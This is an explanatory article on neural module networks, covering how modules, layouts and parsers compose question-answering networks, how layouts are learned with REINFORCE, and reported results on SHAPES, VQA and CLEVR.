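# Neural module networks: how composed modules answer questions, and where hand design and weak supervision limit them

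## What is a neural module network, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A neural module network is a question-answering system that builds a separate neural network for each question from small trained parts, which it reuses across questions. Each part has one narrow job, such as finding the dogs in a photograph, keeping only the black ones, or counting what remains. Jacob Andreas, Marcus Rohrbach, Trevor Darrell and Dan Klein, at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the design in 2015 for questions about images, and later work adapted it to paragraphs of text. In more recent related systems, a language model does the assembly by writing a short program that calls existing vision models. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) counts two such systems, ViperGPT and VisProg, as the latest stage of this line of work.

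### Questions that share parts

To answer either "where is the dog?" or "what color is the dog?" about a photograph, a system first has to find the dog. It then has to report a location for the first question and a color for the second. "Where is the cat?" has the same last step as "where is the dog?" but a different first step. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) argue in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* that a question-answering system should exploit this overlap.

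The neural systems of the time were not designed to do this. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical one. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over a picture, turns the image into a list of numbers. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, turns the question into a second list. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and passes the product through a few more layers, which output a probability for each possible answer. *Visual question answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) still presents this encode, fuse and decode scheme as the usual architecture, though often with large pretrained encoders.

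A network of this kind may well reuse internal features that respond to dogs whatever the question. But it has no identifiable component for finding dogs that someone could check, repair or connect to a new last step. The network also runs the same sequence of operations for every question. That is an odd fit for language, because "is this a truck?" needs one look at the image, while "how many objects are to the left of the toaster?" needs several dependent steps. Andreas and colleagues add that the steps can differ in kind, since repeated convolutions might identify a truck, while counting up to arbitrary numbers probably takes some recurrent computation.

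A second worry was that networks could answer questions through shortcuts. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) compares image-question systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. A network can correctly answer "snow" to "what covers the ground?" without using the image, because people tend to write questions about the ground when snow covers it. A direct network's answer doesn't show whether the network used the image or relied on this pattern.

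### The parts of a module network

*All the dogs are black* is a sentence that a system can mark true or false of an image. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) uses it as an example and turns it into this program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program runs from the inside out. `find[dogs]` takes the image and returns an attention map, a set of weights over image regions, with high weights on the dogs. `filter[black]` takes that map and returns another, with high weights only on the black dogs. `count` turns a map into a number, and `equal` compares two numbers. If the photograph shows five dogs and four are black, the counts are five and four, and the sentence is false.

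Each of the four operations is a module, a small network or function meant to do one reasoning step. Each module has fixed input and output types, which determine how modules can connect. For example, `filter` can take its map from `find` or from another `filter`, while `equal` accepts only numbers. The module inventory is the fixed set of modules that a designer gives the system. The layout, or program, specifies which modules are used for one question and how they connect. The parser maps the question to a layout, and the executor runs the layout on the image or text to produce an answer.

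In the notation of the 2015 paper, the two dog questions become `classify[where](attend[dog])` and `classify[color](attend[dog])`. Here `attend`, one of five original module types, corresponds to `find`, and `classify` predicts a label from the selected region. Both layouts use the same `attend[dog]` module, with the same weights, for the part the questions share.

However, a module's name does not determine what it computes. Andreas and colleagues neither program nor initialise `attend[dog]` to recognise dogs, and `combine[and]`, a module that merges two attention maps, does not start out computing their intersection. The modules are supposed to learn these behaviours in training because they are shared across questions. Every question about a dog uses the weights of `attend[dog]`, sometimes to feed a colour classifier and sometimes a location classifier, and selecting the dog is the behaviour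 that works for all of them. Sharing plausibly pushes the modules towards the intended behaviour but does not guarantee it, since two modules could also learn to divide the work in some other way that gives right answers but matches neither name.

### Why composition seemed to promise more

The larger hope was systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. The idea comes from the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who pointed out in 1988 that no English speaker can understand "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Researchers have disputed ever since whether neural networks can have this property. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) tested the recurrent networks of its day on translating short commands into actions, such as "jump thrice" into three jumps.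 Networks that had learned "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" failed badly on "jump twice".

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) describes a test built from 36 characters and 4 spatial relations, with questions of the form "is there an A left of a B?" There are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions, excluding those that pair a character with itself, but only 40 word meanings. In the hardest version, a system trains on 144 of the questions and is tested on the other 4,896. Those 144 would be enough for a system that had one working part per word and connected the parts correctly. If a system learned each question as a whole, nothing would ensure that it answered the rest correctly. People can immediately answer questions they seldom need to ask, such as whether there is a violin under the car.

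The first module network gave some support to this hope. Andreas and colleagues made a set of yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes, such as whether there is a red shape above a circle. They then removed the longest questions, those whose layouts needed six modules, from the training data. The module network still answered 89.7% of these questions correctly. A conventional network trained on all the questions, including the longest, scored 61.7% on them, the same as always guessing the more common answer. The result is narrower than it looks, because a grammatical parser and hand-written rules supplied the correct structure for the long questions. It shows that the modules kept working when combined into a larger network. Handling longer questions is also different from handling new pairings of words, where Bahdanau and colleagues found that success depends heavily on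 how the modules are connected.

The underlying problem persists in newer architectures. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to apply chains of simple functions to strings of letters. In one setting, the functions were six random one-for-one letter substitutions. Models trained only on final outputs scored zero on unseen chains of every length from two to six, while models also trained on each intermediate string stayed close to perfect.

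Output-only models got better results, in this study and in earlier ones, largely because many test chains looked new but computed a function seen in training. For example, sorting letters and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as doing the two steps in reverse. When Pruthi and colleagues split their more varied functions so that no test chain behaved the same way as a training chain, accuracy fell to a few per cent. Models trained step by step also did worse as functions appeared in positions that were rare in training.

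This evidence is only partly encouraging for module networks. Explicit intermediate steps help a model with new combinations, but the successful models had been shown the correct intermediate results. A module network that learns only from answers has the steps built into its architecture but gets no information about what each one should produce.

### The ancestor: semantic parsing

Semantic parsing, the branch of language processing that turns questions into small programs, is much older than neural module networks. It translates a sentence into a logical expression, then executes the expression against a database or another store of facts. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) gives the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which becomes max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)). The executor looks up the primes, intersects them with the numbers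 below 10 to get {2, 3, 5, 7}, and returns 7. The meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts, a principle often credited to the logician Gottlob Frege, so a short list of operations can cover a wide range of questions.

Early systems of this kind used hand-written rules. LUNAR answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU discussed and moved toy blocks. Both handled fairly complex language but did not extend easily beyond their domains. Statistical parsers later replaced the rules, at first by learning from sentences that experts had paired with the correct logical form. Researchers then found ways to avoid this expensive annotation. In *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (2011), Liang, Jordan and Klein trained a parser on questions and answers alone, treating the logical form as a hidden variable to infer. Klein later co-wrote the first module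 network paper, and module network research kept the terms parser and executor with the same meaning.

Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, took semantic parsing to photographs a year before module networks appeared. Their system first ran an image segmentation program over a picture of a room and wrote its output down as facts, each recording an object's class, colour and position. A semantic parser then turned the question into a logical form, and an inference engine evaluated the form on those facts. Spatial words had fixed definitions: A is left of B if the mean horizontal coordinate of A is the smaller one. Because segmentation makes mistakes, the system did not trust a single list of facts. It sampled many possible worlds, each a different guess at what the objects were, and added up the support for each answer:

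P(A | Q, S) = Σ_W Σ_T P(A | W, T) · P(W | S) · P(T | Q)

where Q is the question, S the segmentation, W a possible world, T a logical form and A the answer.

An earlier approach ran logical queries over a database of facts produced by an image segmenter, so it connected vision and reasoning only through a fixed vocabulary. The facts could not include an object class missing from the segmenter's list, and training on more question-answer pairs could not change the definition of "left of". Andreas and colleagues kept the compositional structure but dropped the logic. They replaced sets of objects in the database with attention maps over the image, and set intersection with a trained module that merges two maps. Values stay continuous until the final answer, so training can use an error in the answer to adjust every module that contributed to it, including those that process pixels. Unlike a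 database intersection, which is correct by definition, a learned one is correct only if training makes it so.

### Modules, layout and training signal

Andreas and colleagues define a model as a collection of modules, each with its own parameters θ_m, plus a layout predictor P that maps a question to a network. Given a question w and an image x, the system builds the network P(w), runs it on x and obtains a probability p(y | w, x; θ) for each answer y. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed answers likely. Every system of this kind therefore needs modules, a layout, and a training signal for both.

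A designer usually chooses the set of modules, and training sets their weights. The layout can come from hand-written rules, a trained parser or a language model. Supervision during training varies in strength. Answer-only (weak) supervision indicates only whether the final answer is right. Program supervision provides the correct layout for a question, and module-output supervision provides the correct intermediate result of a module.

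These choices depend on one another. In 2015, rules fixed the layout, so the answers were used to train only the modules. If the system must also learn its layouts, the same answers have to train both, and a wrong layout that happens to produce the right answer is rewarded as if it were correct. For this reason, trained parsers have often relied on correct programs as extra training data, as *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* notes.

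What a researcher can try thus depends a good deal on what the data contain. Five datasets recur in this literature:

- VQA has about 760,000 questions that people wrote about some 250,000 images, mostly photographs, and Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question but no programs.
- CLEVR, by Johnson and colleagues, has 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes and about a million generated questions, each with the program that answers it. A companion split called CoGenT, which *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes, changes the pairings of colour and shape between training and test.
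- NLVR2 has 107,292 examples in which Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, pair an English sentence with two photographs, and the only label is true or false.
- DROP has 96,567 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, let question writers submit only questions that an existing reading system got wrong.
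- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles, such as the birth date of Radiohead's singer, where the reader must first work out who that is. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, also had the question writers mark the sentences that support each answer.

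## How does the original network turn a question into connected modules?

Andreas and colleagues built their first network from five types of module and chose each layout using an existing grammatical parser and a few hand-written rules. *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), published at the computer vision conference CVPR, presented a second version that changed parts of the model and renamed three of the modules.

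### Five types of module

Before any module runs, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. The modules then exchange this grid, attention maps over it, and labels, which give a probability for each possible answer. The table gives each module's 2015 name and, in brackets, its later name where that differs, as Feng lists them in the course slides *Neural Module Networks*.

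| Module | Input → output | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| `attend` (`find`) | image → attention map | Multiplies the features at each position by a weight vector, giving one score per position |
| `re-attend` (`transform`) | attention map → attention map | Passes the whole map through two fully connected layers, the first with 32 units |
| `combine` | two attention maps → attention map | Runs a learned filter over the two maps stacked together |
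| `classify` (`describe`) | image and attention map → label | Averages the image features, using the map as weights, and turns the average into answer probabilities |
| `measure` | attention map → label | Turns the map alone into answer probabilities |

The word in square brackets picks out one instance of a module type. `attend[red]` and `attend[dog]` do the same computation with different weights. If x_i is the feature vector at position i, the score a_i at that position is w_red · x_i for `attend[red]` and w_dog · x_i for `attend[dog]`. Similarly, `re-attend[above]` should shift the high values of a map upwards, and `re-attend[not]` should move them off the regions they currently mark. `combine[and]` should keep what both maps mark, and `combine[except]` should keep what only the first map marks.

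A module's input types limit what it can learn. `re-attend` receives a map but no image, so `re-attend[above]` can move a selection but cannot find anything new. `measure` also receives only a map, which is why the maps are unnormalised, meaning that their values need not add up to one. If they did, a map marking one circle would have the same total as a map marking three, and `measure` could hardly count the circles or detect that there were none.

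### From grammar to layout

Andreas and colleagues first ran each question through the Stanford Parser, which produces a dependency parse, a list of grammatical links between pairs of words. Andre He's walk-through, *Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering*, shows the parse of "What color is the truck?". One link attaches "what" to "color", another makes "color" an object of the verb, and a third makes "truck" the verb's subject. The parser also reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "kites" and "kite" lead to the same module.

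The system then keeps only the links near the question word and drops small words such as "the", leaving a short symbolic form, here `color(truck)`. "What type of cakes were they?" and "what type of cake is it?" both become `type(cake)`. This can discard useful detail. "What is standing in the field?" becomes `what(stand)`, although the parser linked "field" to "stand", so a network built from this form would look for standing things anywhere in the picture.

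Fixed rules turn the symbolic form into a layout:

- A leaf, meaning a word with nothing beneath it, becomes an `attend` module.
- An inner node becomes `re-attend` if it has one input and `combine` if it has two.
- The root becomes `measure` for a yes-or-no question and `classify` for any other.

`color(truck)` therefore becomes `classify[color](attend[truck])`. For "Is there a circle next to a square?" the symbolic form is `is(circle, next-to(square))`. The words "circle" and "square" become `attend` modules, and "next-to" becomes `re-attend` because it has one input. The root has two inputs, but `measure` accepts only one map. In the layouts that Andreas and colleagues give for such questions, there is a `combine[and]` below the root, which matches no word in the question. Their examples also depart from the rule for roots in "how many" questions, which end in `measure[count]`.

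These rules produced 66,549 distinct layouts from the VQA training questions, using 1,995 module instances. The largest layouts had only four modules, because Andreas and colleagues found that simple expressions worked best for questions about photographs. The executor does not depend on where a layout comes from, so, as they point out, a user could write one directly in the style of a database query, such as `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))`, and run it on the trained modules.

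### A worked example

"Is there a red shape above a circle?" produces a layout of five modules:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

There is no `attend[shape]`, since every object in the dataset for which Andreas and colleagues wrote this question is a shape. Take an invented image with nine cells:

```
red triangle    (empty)           blue square
blue circle     red square        (empty)
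(empty)         green triangle    red circle
```

The right answer is yes, because the red triangle stands directly above the blue circle. The image also has some traps. The red square is above a triangle, and the red circle in the corner is both red and a circle but has nothing beneath it. If each map has one value per cell, a well-trained network might produce these four maps:

```
attend[red]     attend[circle]    re-attend[above]    combine[and]
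0.9 0.0 0.1     0.1 0.0 0.1       0.9 0.1 0.0         0.8 0.0 0.0
0.1 0.8 0.0     0.9 0.1 0.0       0.0 0.1 0.8         0.0 0.0 0.0
0.0 0.1 0.9     0.0 0.1 0.8       0.0 0.0 0.0         0.0 0.0 0.0
```

`attend[red]` gives high scores to the three red cells, and `attend[circle]` to the two circles. `re-attend[above]` shifts the circle map up one row, so its output marks the cells directly above a circle and its bottom row is empty. The module's layers have to learn this shift as a table of connections between cells because they have no built-in representation of up and down.

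In this example, `combine[and]` adds the two maps, subtracts one and replaces negative results with zero. The top-left cell gets 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The centre cell gets 0.8 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.1, which becomes zero, and the corner with the red circle gets 0.9 + 0.0 − 1 = −0.1, which also becomes zero. A learned filter with weights of 1 and 1 and an offset of −1 would do this.

`measure[is]` then checks whether the map is empty. Suppose its score for "yes" is ten times the map's total, minus four, and its score for "no" is always zero. The total is 0.8, so "yes" scores 4, and the usual conversion to a probability, e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), gives 98%. If the triangle were blue, its cell in the red map might be 0.1. The combined map would then be zero everywhere, "yes" would score −4, and its probability would fall to 2%.

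### How the modules learn their jobs

Training maximises the sum of log p(y | w, x; θ), the log-probability of the correct answer, over all training examples. The assembled modules form one ordinary neural network, so standard backpropagation works. If the network in the example gave "yes" only a 60% probability, training would raise the top-left value of the combined map, partly by raising the red score of that cell and the circle score of the cell beneath it.

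Only sharing weights across questions pushes each module towards its named job. Suppose `attend[circle]` marked the cell above each circle and `re-attend[above]` passed its input on unchanged. The network would still answer the question about red shapes above circles correctly, but it would get "Is a circle red?" wrong, because that layout intersects the circle map directly with the red map. Slides for a talk by Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, *Neural Module Networks*, describe this specialisation as "driven entirely by context".

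How well this works must depend on how often an instance occurs, and in how many different layouts. The network for coloured shapes had only eight instances, so each took part in many questions. The network for photographs had 1,995, and one such as `attend[llama]` probably occurred in a few similar questions, so the modules could much more easily learn a wrong division of work. Uneven use also meant that some weights received many more updates than others. Andreas and colleagues found that AdaDelta, which uses a separate learning rate for each weight, performed substantially better than simple gradient descent.

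### Why the network also reads the whole question

The complete system also includes an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units that reads the full question and predicts an answer without any modules. One reason for adding it is that the parser discards grammar that can affect the answer. "What is flying?" and "what are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, but the expected answers are "kite" and "kites". The other reason is to use background knowledge. If a picture of a bear is dark or blurred, "brown" is a more sensible guess for its colour than "green".

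In the 2015 version, the final prediction is a geometric average of the modules' and the LSTM's probabilities, with weights that depend on the question and the image. Suppose the modules give "green" 0.5 and "brown" 0.4, while the LSTM gives "green" 0.05 and "brown" 0.8. With equal weights, "green" gets √(0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16 and "brown" gets √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.57, so the system answers "brown". According to Feng, the conference version combines the two paths earlier, by adding a transformed summary of the question to the output of the root module. Further layers then turn the sum into an answer.

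The LSTM can supply an answer from the question's wording alone, which is the shortcut that worried critics of conventional networks. A correct answer from the full system is therefore weak evidence that the modules found the right thing in the image.

### Results on coloured shapes

Most questions in the photograph datasets of the time needed only one or two pieces of information. Andreas and colleagues therefore made SHAPES, their set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes on a 3 by 3 grid. It has 244 questions and 15,616 images, or 64 images per question. The layouts contain between four and six modules. The comparison system was a conventional network that feeds image features and the question to an LSTM. The scores are percentages of correct answers, by number of modules in the layout:

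| | 4 modules | 5 modules | 6 modules | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 64.4 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| Conventional network | 71.9 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| Module network | 89.7 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| Module network, no six-module questions in training | 97.7 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

The conventional network learned something about the shortest questions but nothing measurable about the rest, so it is a weak baseline. The talk slides include a stronger baseline, a network with attention but no modules, which scored 76.5% overall. The module network's lead over this baseline is 14 points, down from 25 but still large.

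On six-module questions, the module network scored higher when they were left out of training (89.7%) than when they were included (85.2%). The difference is probably noise, since Andreas and colleagues report one score per condition and few test questions are that long. The last row also probably contains a misprint. The other rows imply that about 31% of the test questions had four modules, 56% had five and 13% had six, which would make the last row's average about 93%, not 90.8%. Whichever number is wrong, the score on the longest questions is still far above the 61.7% from guessing.

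In one of the errors that Andreas and colleagues print, the system built the right layout for "is a red shape blue?", `measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], attend[blue]))`, but answered yes. No cell can be both red and blue, so a correct intersection would have been empty. At least one module therefore did not perform the function it is named for, even on simple drawings with a correct layout. Andreas and colleagues say that the colour detectors and map transformations behaved as expected, but they support this with example maps and not with a measurement.

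### Results on photographs

On VQA, the image features came from a large network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs, and the 2015 version left that network unchanged. The table compares the module network with competing systems on test-dev, one of the two VQA test portions. The last two rows come from a follow-up paper by Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, which compares a new system with the original one.

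| | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM that reads only the question | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Conventional network with image and question | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Modules without the LSTM (2015) | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| Modules with the LSTM (2015) | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |
| Original module network, as listed in 2016 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 58.6 |
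| Attention network without modules | 79.3 | 36.6 | 46.1 | 58.7 |

The modules alone scored 42.7%, six points below a question-only LSTM. Adding the system's LSTM, which contains no modules, raised the score by 12 points to 54.8%. The modules did contribute something, since the full system beat the question-only LSTM by six points. It did best on the "other" questions, which ask for an object or an attribute and suit a layout such as `classify[color](attend[tie])`. Its overall gain over the conventional network with access to the image, though, was about one point.

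On yes-or-no questions, the 2015 system did slightly worse than the LSTM given only the text. After inspecting the training scores, Andreas and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely. They identified the `measure` module as the part to redesign.

The published figures are higher. The follow-up paper lists the original network at 58.6% on this portion and 58.7% on test-standard, where the 2015 version had 55.1%. Feng's slides mention that the conference version used an image network further trained to write captions, as well as the new way of merging in the LSTM. Better image features may well explain much of the gain, in which case it is little evidence for modules. The attention network in the last row had no layouts and reached 58.9% on test-standard, so in 2016 the original design was level with a good conventional system on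 photographs. It had a large advantage only on synthetic images, whose questions Andreas and colleagues had designed to need several steps.

### Where the parser fails

Part of the network's weakness on photographs came from its layouts. Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the VQA training set by hand. They judged that the parser handled 80 to 90% of questions about simple object properties correctly, but tended to pick up irrelevant words from longer questions. It turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)` when the correct parse was `is(people, work)`. Training cannot fix this error because the network never receives the word it needs.

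Some of the printed errors are worse, and Gonzalez reproduces them in the lecture slides *Neural Modular Networks*. "Where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay?" became `classify[where](attend[watch])`, which leaves out the cat, the horse and the hay, so the system could only guess. It answered "pen" instead of "barn", which Andreas and colleagues describe as a plausible guess unrelated to the image. "What is stuffed with toothbrushes wrapped in plastic?" became `classify[what](attend[stuff])`, and the answer "container" was marked wrong because the expected word was "cup".

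The rules failed on CLEVR's long generated questions. Johnson et al. (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, ran the existing parsing code on CLEVR questions to compare module networks with their own system. They print the results for ten random questions. For four of them, the parser returned a default fragment, `(_what _thing)`, which is unrelated to the question. One of the four was "The tiny cube has what color?", so length was not the only problem. The unusual position of "what" may have been enough to cause that failure.

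When the parser did return something, it usually left out an essential part of the question. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?" it produced fragments with "purple" and "big" but none with "cylinder". It reduced "Are there more small blue spheres than tiny green things?" to a check for something blue and spherical. A network built from that layout could answer yes whenever the scene had a blue sphere, however many green things there were. Johnson and colleagues left module networks out of their experiments for this reason, so their paper has no CLEVR score for the original design.

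Their test used code written for VQA questions, so it doesn't show how well the modules themselves can work. Andreas and colleagues had already used different settings for SHAPES, whose questions need deeper layouts. Someone could perhaps have written a third set of rules for CLEVR, whose questions come from templates. But each new style of question would have needed more work by hand, and people writing freely do not follow templates. *Learning to Reason* (2017), which trains a network to predict layouts, describes the off-the-shelf parsers in earlier module networks as "brittle".

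In 2015, Andreas and colleagues suggested that learning layouts and modules together could correct parser errors. The 2016 follow-up, whose code Johnson and colleagues ran, was the first attempt at this. It trains a component to choose among several candidate layouts, but hand-written rules still assemble those candidates from a dependency parse. If every candidate omits a cylinder mentioned in the question, the component cannot restore it.

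## Can the network learn its own layout?

A module network that predicts its own layouts would not need a grammatical parser or new rules for each style of question. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers built four kinds of system that learn some or all of the layout. They differ in how much they learn in training and what a person must still supply, but all four face the same technical obstacle.

### Why backpropagation stops at the layout

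Backpropagation can train the modules of an assembled network by adjusting each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the error. It cannot train the choice of layout this way, because a layout either contains a module or does not. Suppose a trained parser gives `combine` a probability of 0.6 and `re-attend` 0.4 at some point in the layout, and the system takes the more probable one. Changing the probabilities to 0.59 and 0.41 leaves the layout, the answer and the error unchanged. The derivative is zero, so backpropagation has no direction in which to adjust the parser.

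The usual way round this is REINFORCE, a rule for learning from rewards that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The parser, with weights θ, defines a probability p_θ(z | q) for each layout z given the question q. During training, the system samples a layout, runs it and receives a reward r(z), for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the average reward J is:

∇_θ J = E_{z ~ p_θ(z | q)} [ (r(z) − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(z | q) ]

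Here E is the average over sampled layouts, and b is a baseline, usually a running average of recent rewards. The gradient uses only the reward's value, not its derivative. Each update makes a sampled layout more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all layouts sum to one and ∇ log p therefore averages to zero.

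In an invented example, a question has two possible layouts. The right layout has a probability of 0.2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The wrong layout, which leaves out a module, has a probability of 0.8 and gives the right answer 60% of the time, which is easy to reach on a yes-or-no question. If a single score sets the odds between the two, the average update to that score is 0.048 in favour of the right layout. Without a baseline, the standard deviation of a single update is about 0.36, more than seven times the average. A baseline of 0.66, the average reward here, cuts the standard deviation to about 0.16. Training still needs many samples to find the right direction, and the example assumes the modules already work.

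### Choosing among a parser's candidates

In their 2016 follow-up, Andreas and colleagues kept the parser and trained a network to choose among the layouts suggested by the parse. Rules collect the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached to the question word or to a form of "to be", and turn each into a fragment. For "What cities are in Georgia?" the fragments are `find[city]` and `relate[in](lookup[Georgia])`. `lookup` puts all its attention on one known database entry, and `relate` moves attention from there to related entries. The rules then take every non-empty subset of the fragments, join its members with an `and` module, and put one of two possible modules on top. Two fragments have three such subsets, so this question has six candidate layouts.

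A small network scores each candidate using an LSTM summary of the question and features such as the number of modules of each type. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scoring all the candidates takes little computation, but running all their networks on a large image would take a lot. The system therefore samples one candidate per training step and applies REINFORCE, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the reward. Ordinary backpropagation trains the modules in the sampled layout. Training needs only questions, answers and the images or database entries they refer to, but the designer still supplies the parser, the fragment rules and the module inventory.

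On VQA's test-standard portion, the score rose from 58.7% with fixed layouts to 59.4% with learned layout choice. This barely tested layout choice, because Andreas and colleagues got their best results on photographs with very simple candidate layouts, which used three module types and joined at most two fragments. They also tried GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about United States geography, where the learned choice scored 54.3% against 51.7% for fixed layouts, a difference of about seven questions. The gain was larger, from 35.7% to 42.9%, on a version that separates "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", since the two need different top modules. There is no CLEVR result because the parser failed on CLEVR's questions, which left the scorer with no useful layouts to choose from.

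### Imitating an expert

*Learning to Reason* (2017) introduced the End-to-End Module Network (N2NMN), which predicts the layout directly from the question and can therefore produce layouts that no rule would have suggested. Its modules receive a weighted mixture of the question's words instead of one fixed word such as `dog`, as in earlier networks. The network learns the weights.

The designer still supplies the module inventory and, for good results, an expert layout for each training question. The network learns to imitate these layouts while the answers train the modules. On CLEVR, the layouts came from the program annotations of all 700,000 training questions. For photographs, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) note in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that the expert layouts came from a syntactic parser, so training still depended on a parser.

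In the reported comparison, N2NMN scored 83.7% on CLEVR with expert layouts and 69.0% when it had to find its layouts from answers. An attention network with no modules scored 69.8%. N2NMN therefore made little more than half as many errors as the attention network when it had expert layouts, but was no better without them.

On the much simpler SHAPES questions, N2NMN reached 96.2% without any expert layouts. Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, object that the layouts it found there were not compositional. Information about the question reaches the modules through the word mixtures, so a network can answer correctly even when its layout does not describe the question. The difference between the datasets probably also comes from the size of the search space. SHAPES programs have at most 6 steps, each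 chosen from 12 symbols, which allows about 3 million sequences of maximum length, while CLEVR programs have up to 25 steps, each chosen from 40 symbols, which allows about 10^40.

### A program generator and an execution engine

In 2017, Johnson and colleagues divided the system into two trained networks. A program generator translates the question into a program, and an execution engine assembles the matching modules and runs them on the image.

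The generator consists of two LSTMs. One reads the question into a vector, and the other writes the program from that vector, one function at a time. A program is a tree, so the generator writes it as a list that starts at the root and completes each branch before starting the next. "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" would become something like this:

`equal_size, query_size, unique, filter_shape[cube], scene, query_size, unique, filter_shape[sphere], scene`

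Each function takes a known number of inputs, so the system can rebuild the tree from the list. For example, `equal_size` takes two: the first runs up to the first `scene`, and the second is the rest. The system fills in missing inputs with `scene` and drops extra functions, so every program the generator writes can run, whether or not it makes sense.

The modules are more uniform than in earlier networks. Each is a small stack of convolutional layers that takes and returns a 14 by 14 grid with 128 numbers per position, and a module with two inputs first merges them. A shared classifier turns the last module's grid into an answer. Before training, modules differ only in their names and number of inputs. The designer no longer has to decide how `count` or `filter` should work, but still supplies the list of functions and some correct programs.

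If every question comes with its program, the two networks can train separately. With fewer programs, Johnson and colleagues train in three stages:

1. The generator trains alone on a small set of questions and their correct programs.
2. The generator stays fixed, and the engine trains on all the questions, using the programs that the generator predicts.
3. Both train together on questions and answers only. REINFORCE adjusts the generator, with a reward of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, less a running average of past rewards.

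The order matters because the two networks depend on each other. If the modules are untrained, a correct program earns no more reward than a wrong one, and if the programs are random, the modules cannot learn consistent functions. Joint training can fail if it starts too early. Vedantam and colleagues ran this method on SHAPES with correct programs for only 15% of the distinct questions. The generator produced the right program 48% of the time after the first stage, but never after joint training. The system's final test accuracy was 61%, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer.

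On CLEVR, the system scored 96.9% with all 700,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 88.6% with 9,000. Human workers scored 92.6% on a sample of the questions, and the best network without modules that Johnson and colleagues tested scored 73.2%. With 9,000 programs, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 76.1% on questions that ask whether one number is less than another and from 92.7% to 79.7% on counting, but stayed at 97.8% on questions about whether two objects have the same size. Hu and colleagues report that the system does not converge without any programs.

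### Longer questions and questions from people

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the generator could write programs longer than those it had learned from. They divided CLEVR's question families, groups of questions with the same program structure, into short families, whose programs averaged fewer than 16 functions, and long ones. They then trained the system only on short questions, with correct programs for some of them. The paper gives the number of these programs as 18,000 in its description of the test and 25,000 in its results.

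The system scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones. An attention network without modules, trained on the same short questions, scored 74.2% and 64.3%. On long questions, the module network was nine points worse than the attention network and only about seven points better than an LSTM that never saw the image.

The errors published by Johnson and colleagues suggest that the generator was at fault. One question asks whether there are more matte blocks in front of a small yellow cylinder than red rubber spheres to the left of a large red shiny cylinder. The correct program has 20 functions. The generator wrote one with 15, which compares the number of blocks with the number of large red shiny cylinders and leaves out the spheres. The program uses objects from the question but ends too early, and the programs the generator was trained on were also shorter.

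The original module network handled questions longer than any in its training, but its layouts came from hand-written rules. When the network predicts the layout itself, the layout predictor has the generalisation problem that modules were meant to solve.

Johnson and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by training the generator further on both short and long questions, using only the answers and keeping the modules fixed. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, compared with 67.8% for the plain baseline trained on the same mixture. Because the modules did not change, the whole gain came from better programs. REINFORCE can evidently teach new program structures once the modules work, although accuracy on long questions was still far below the 95.6% on short ones.

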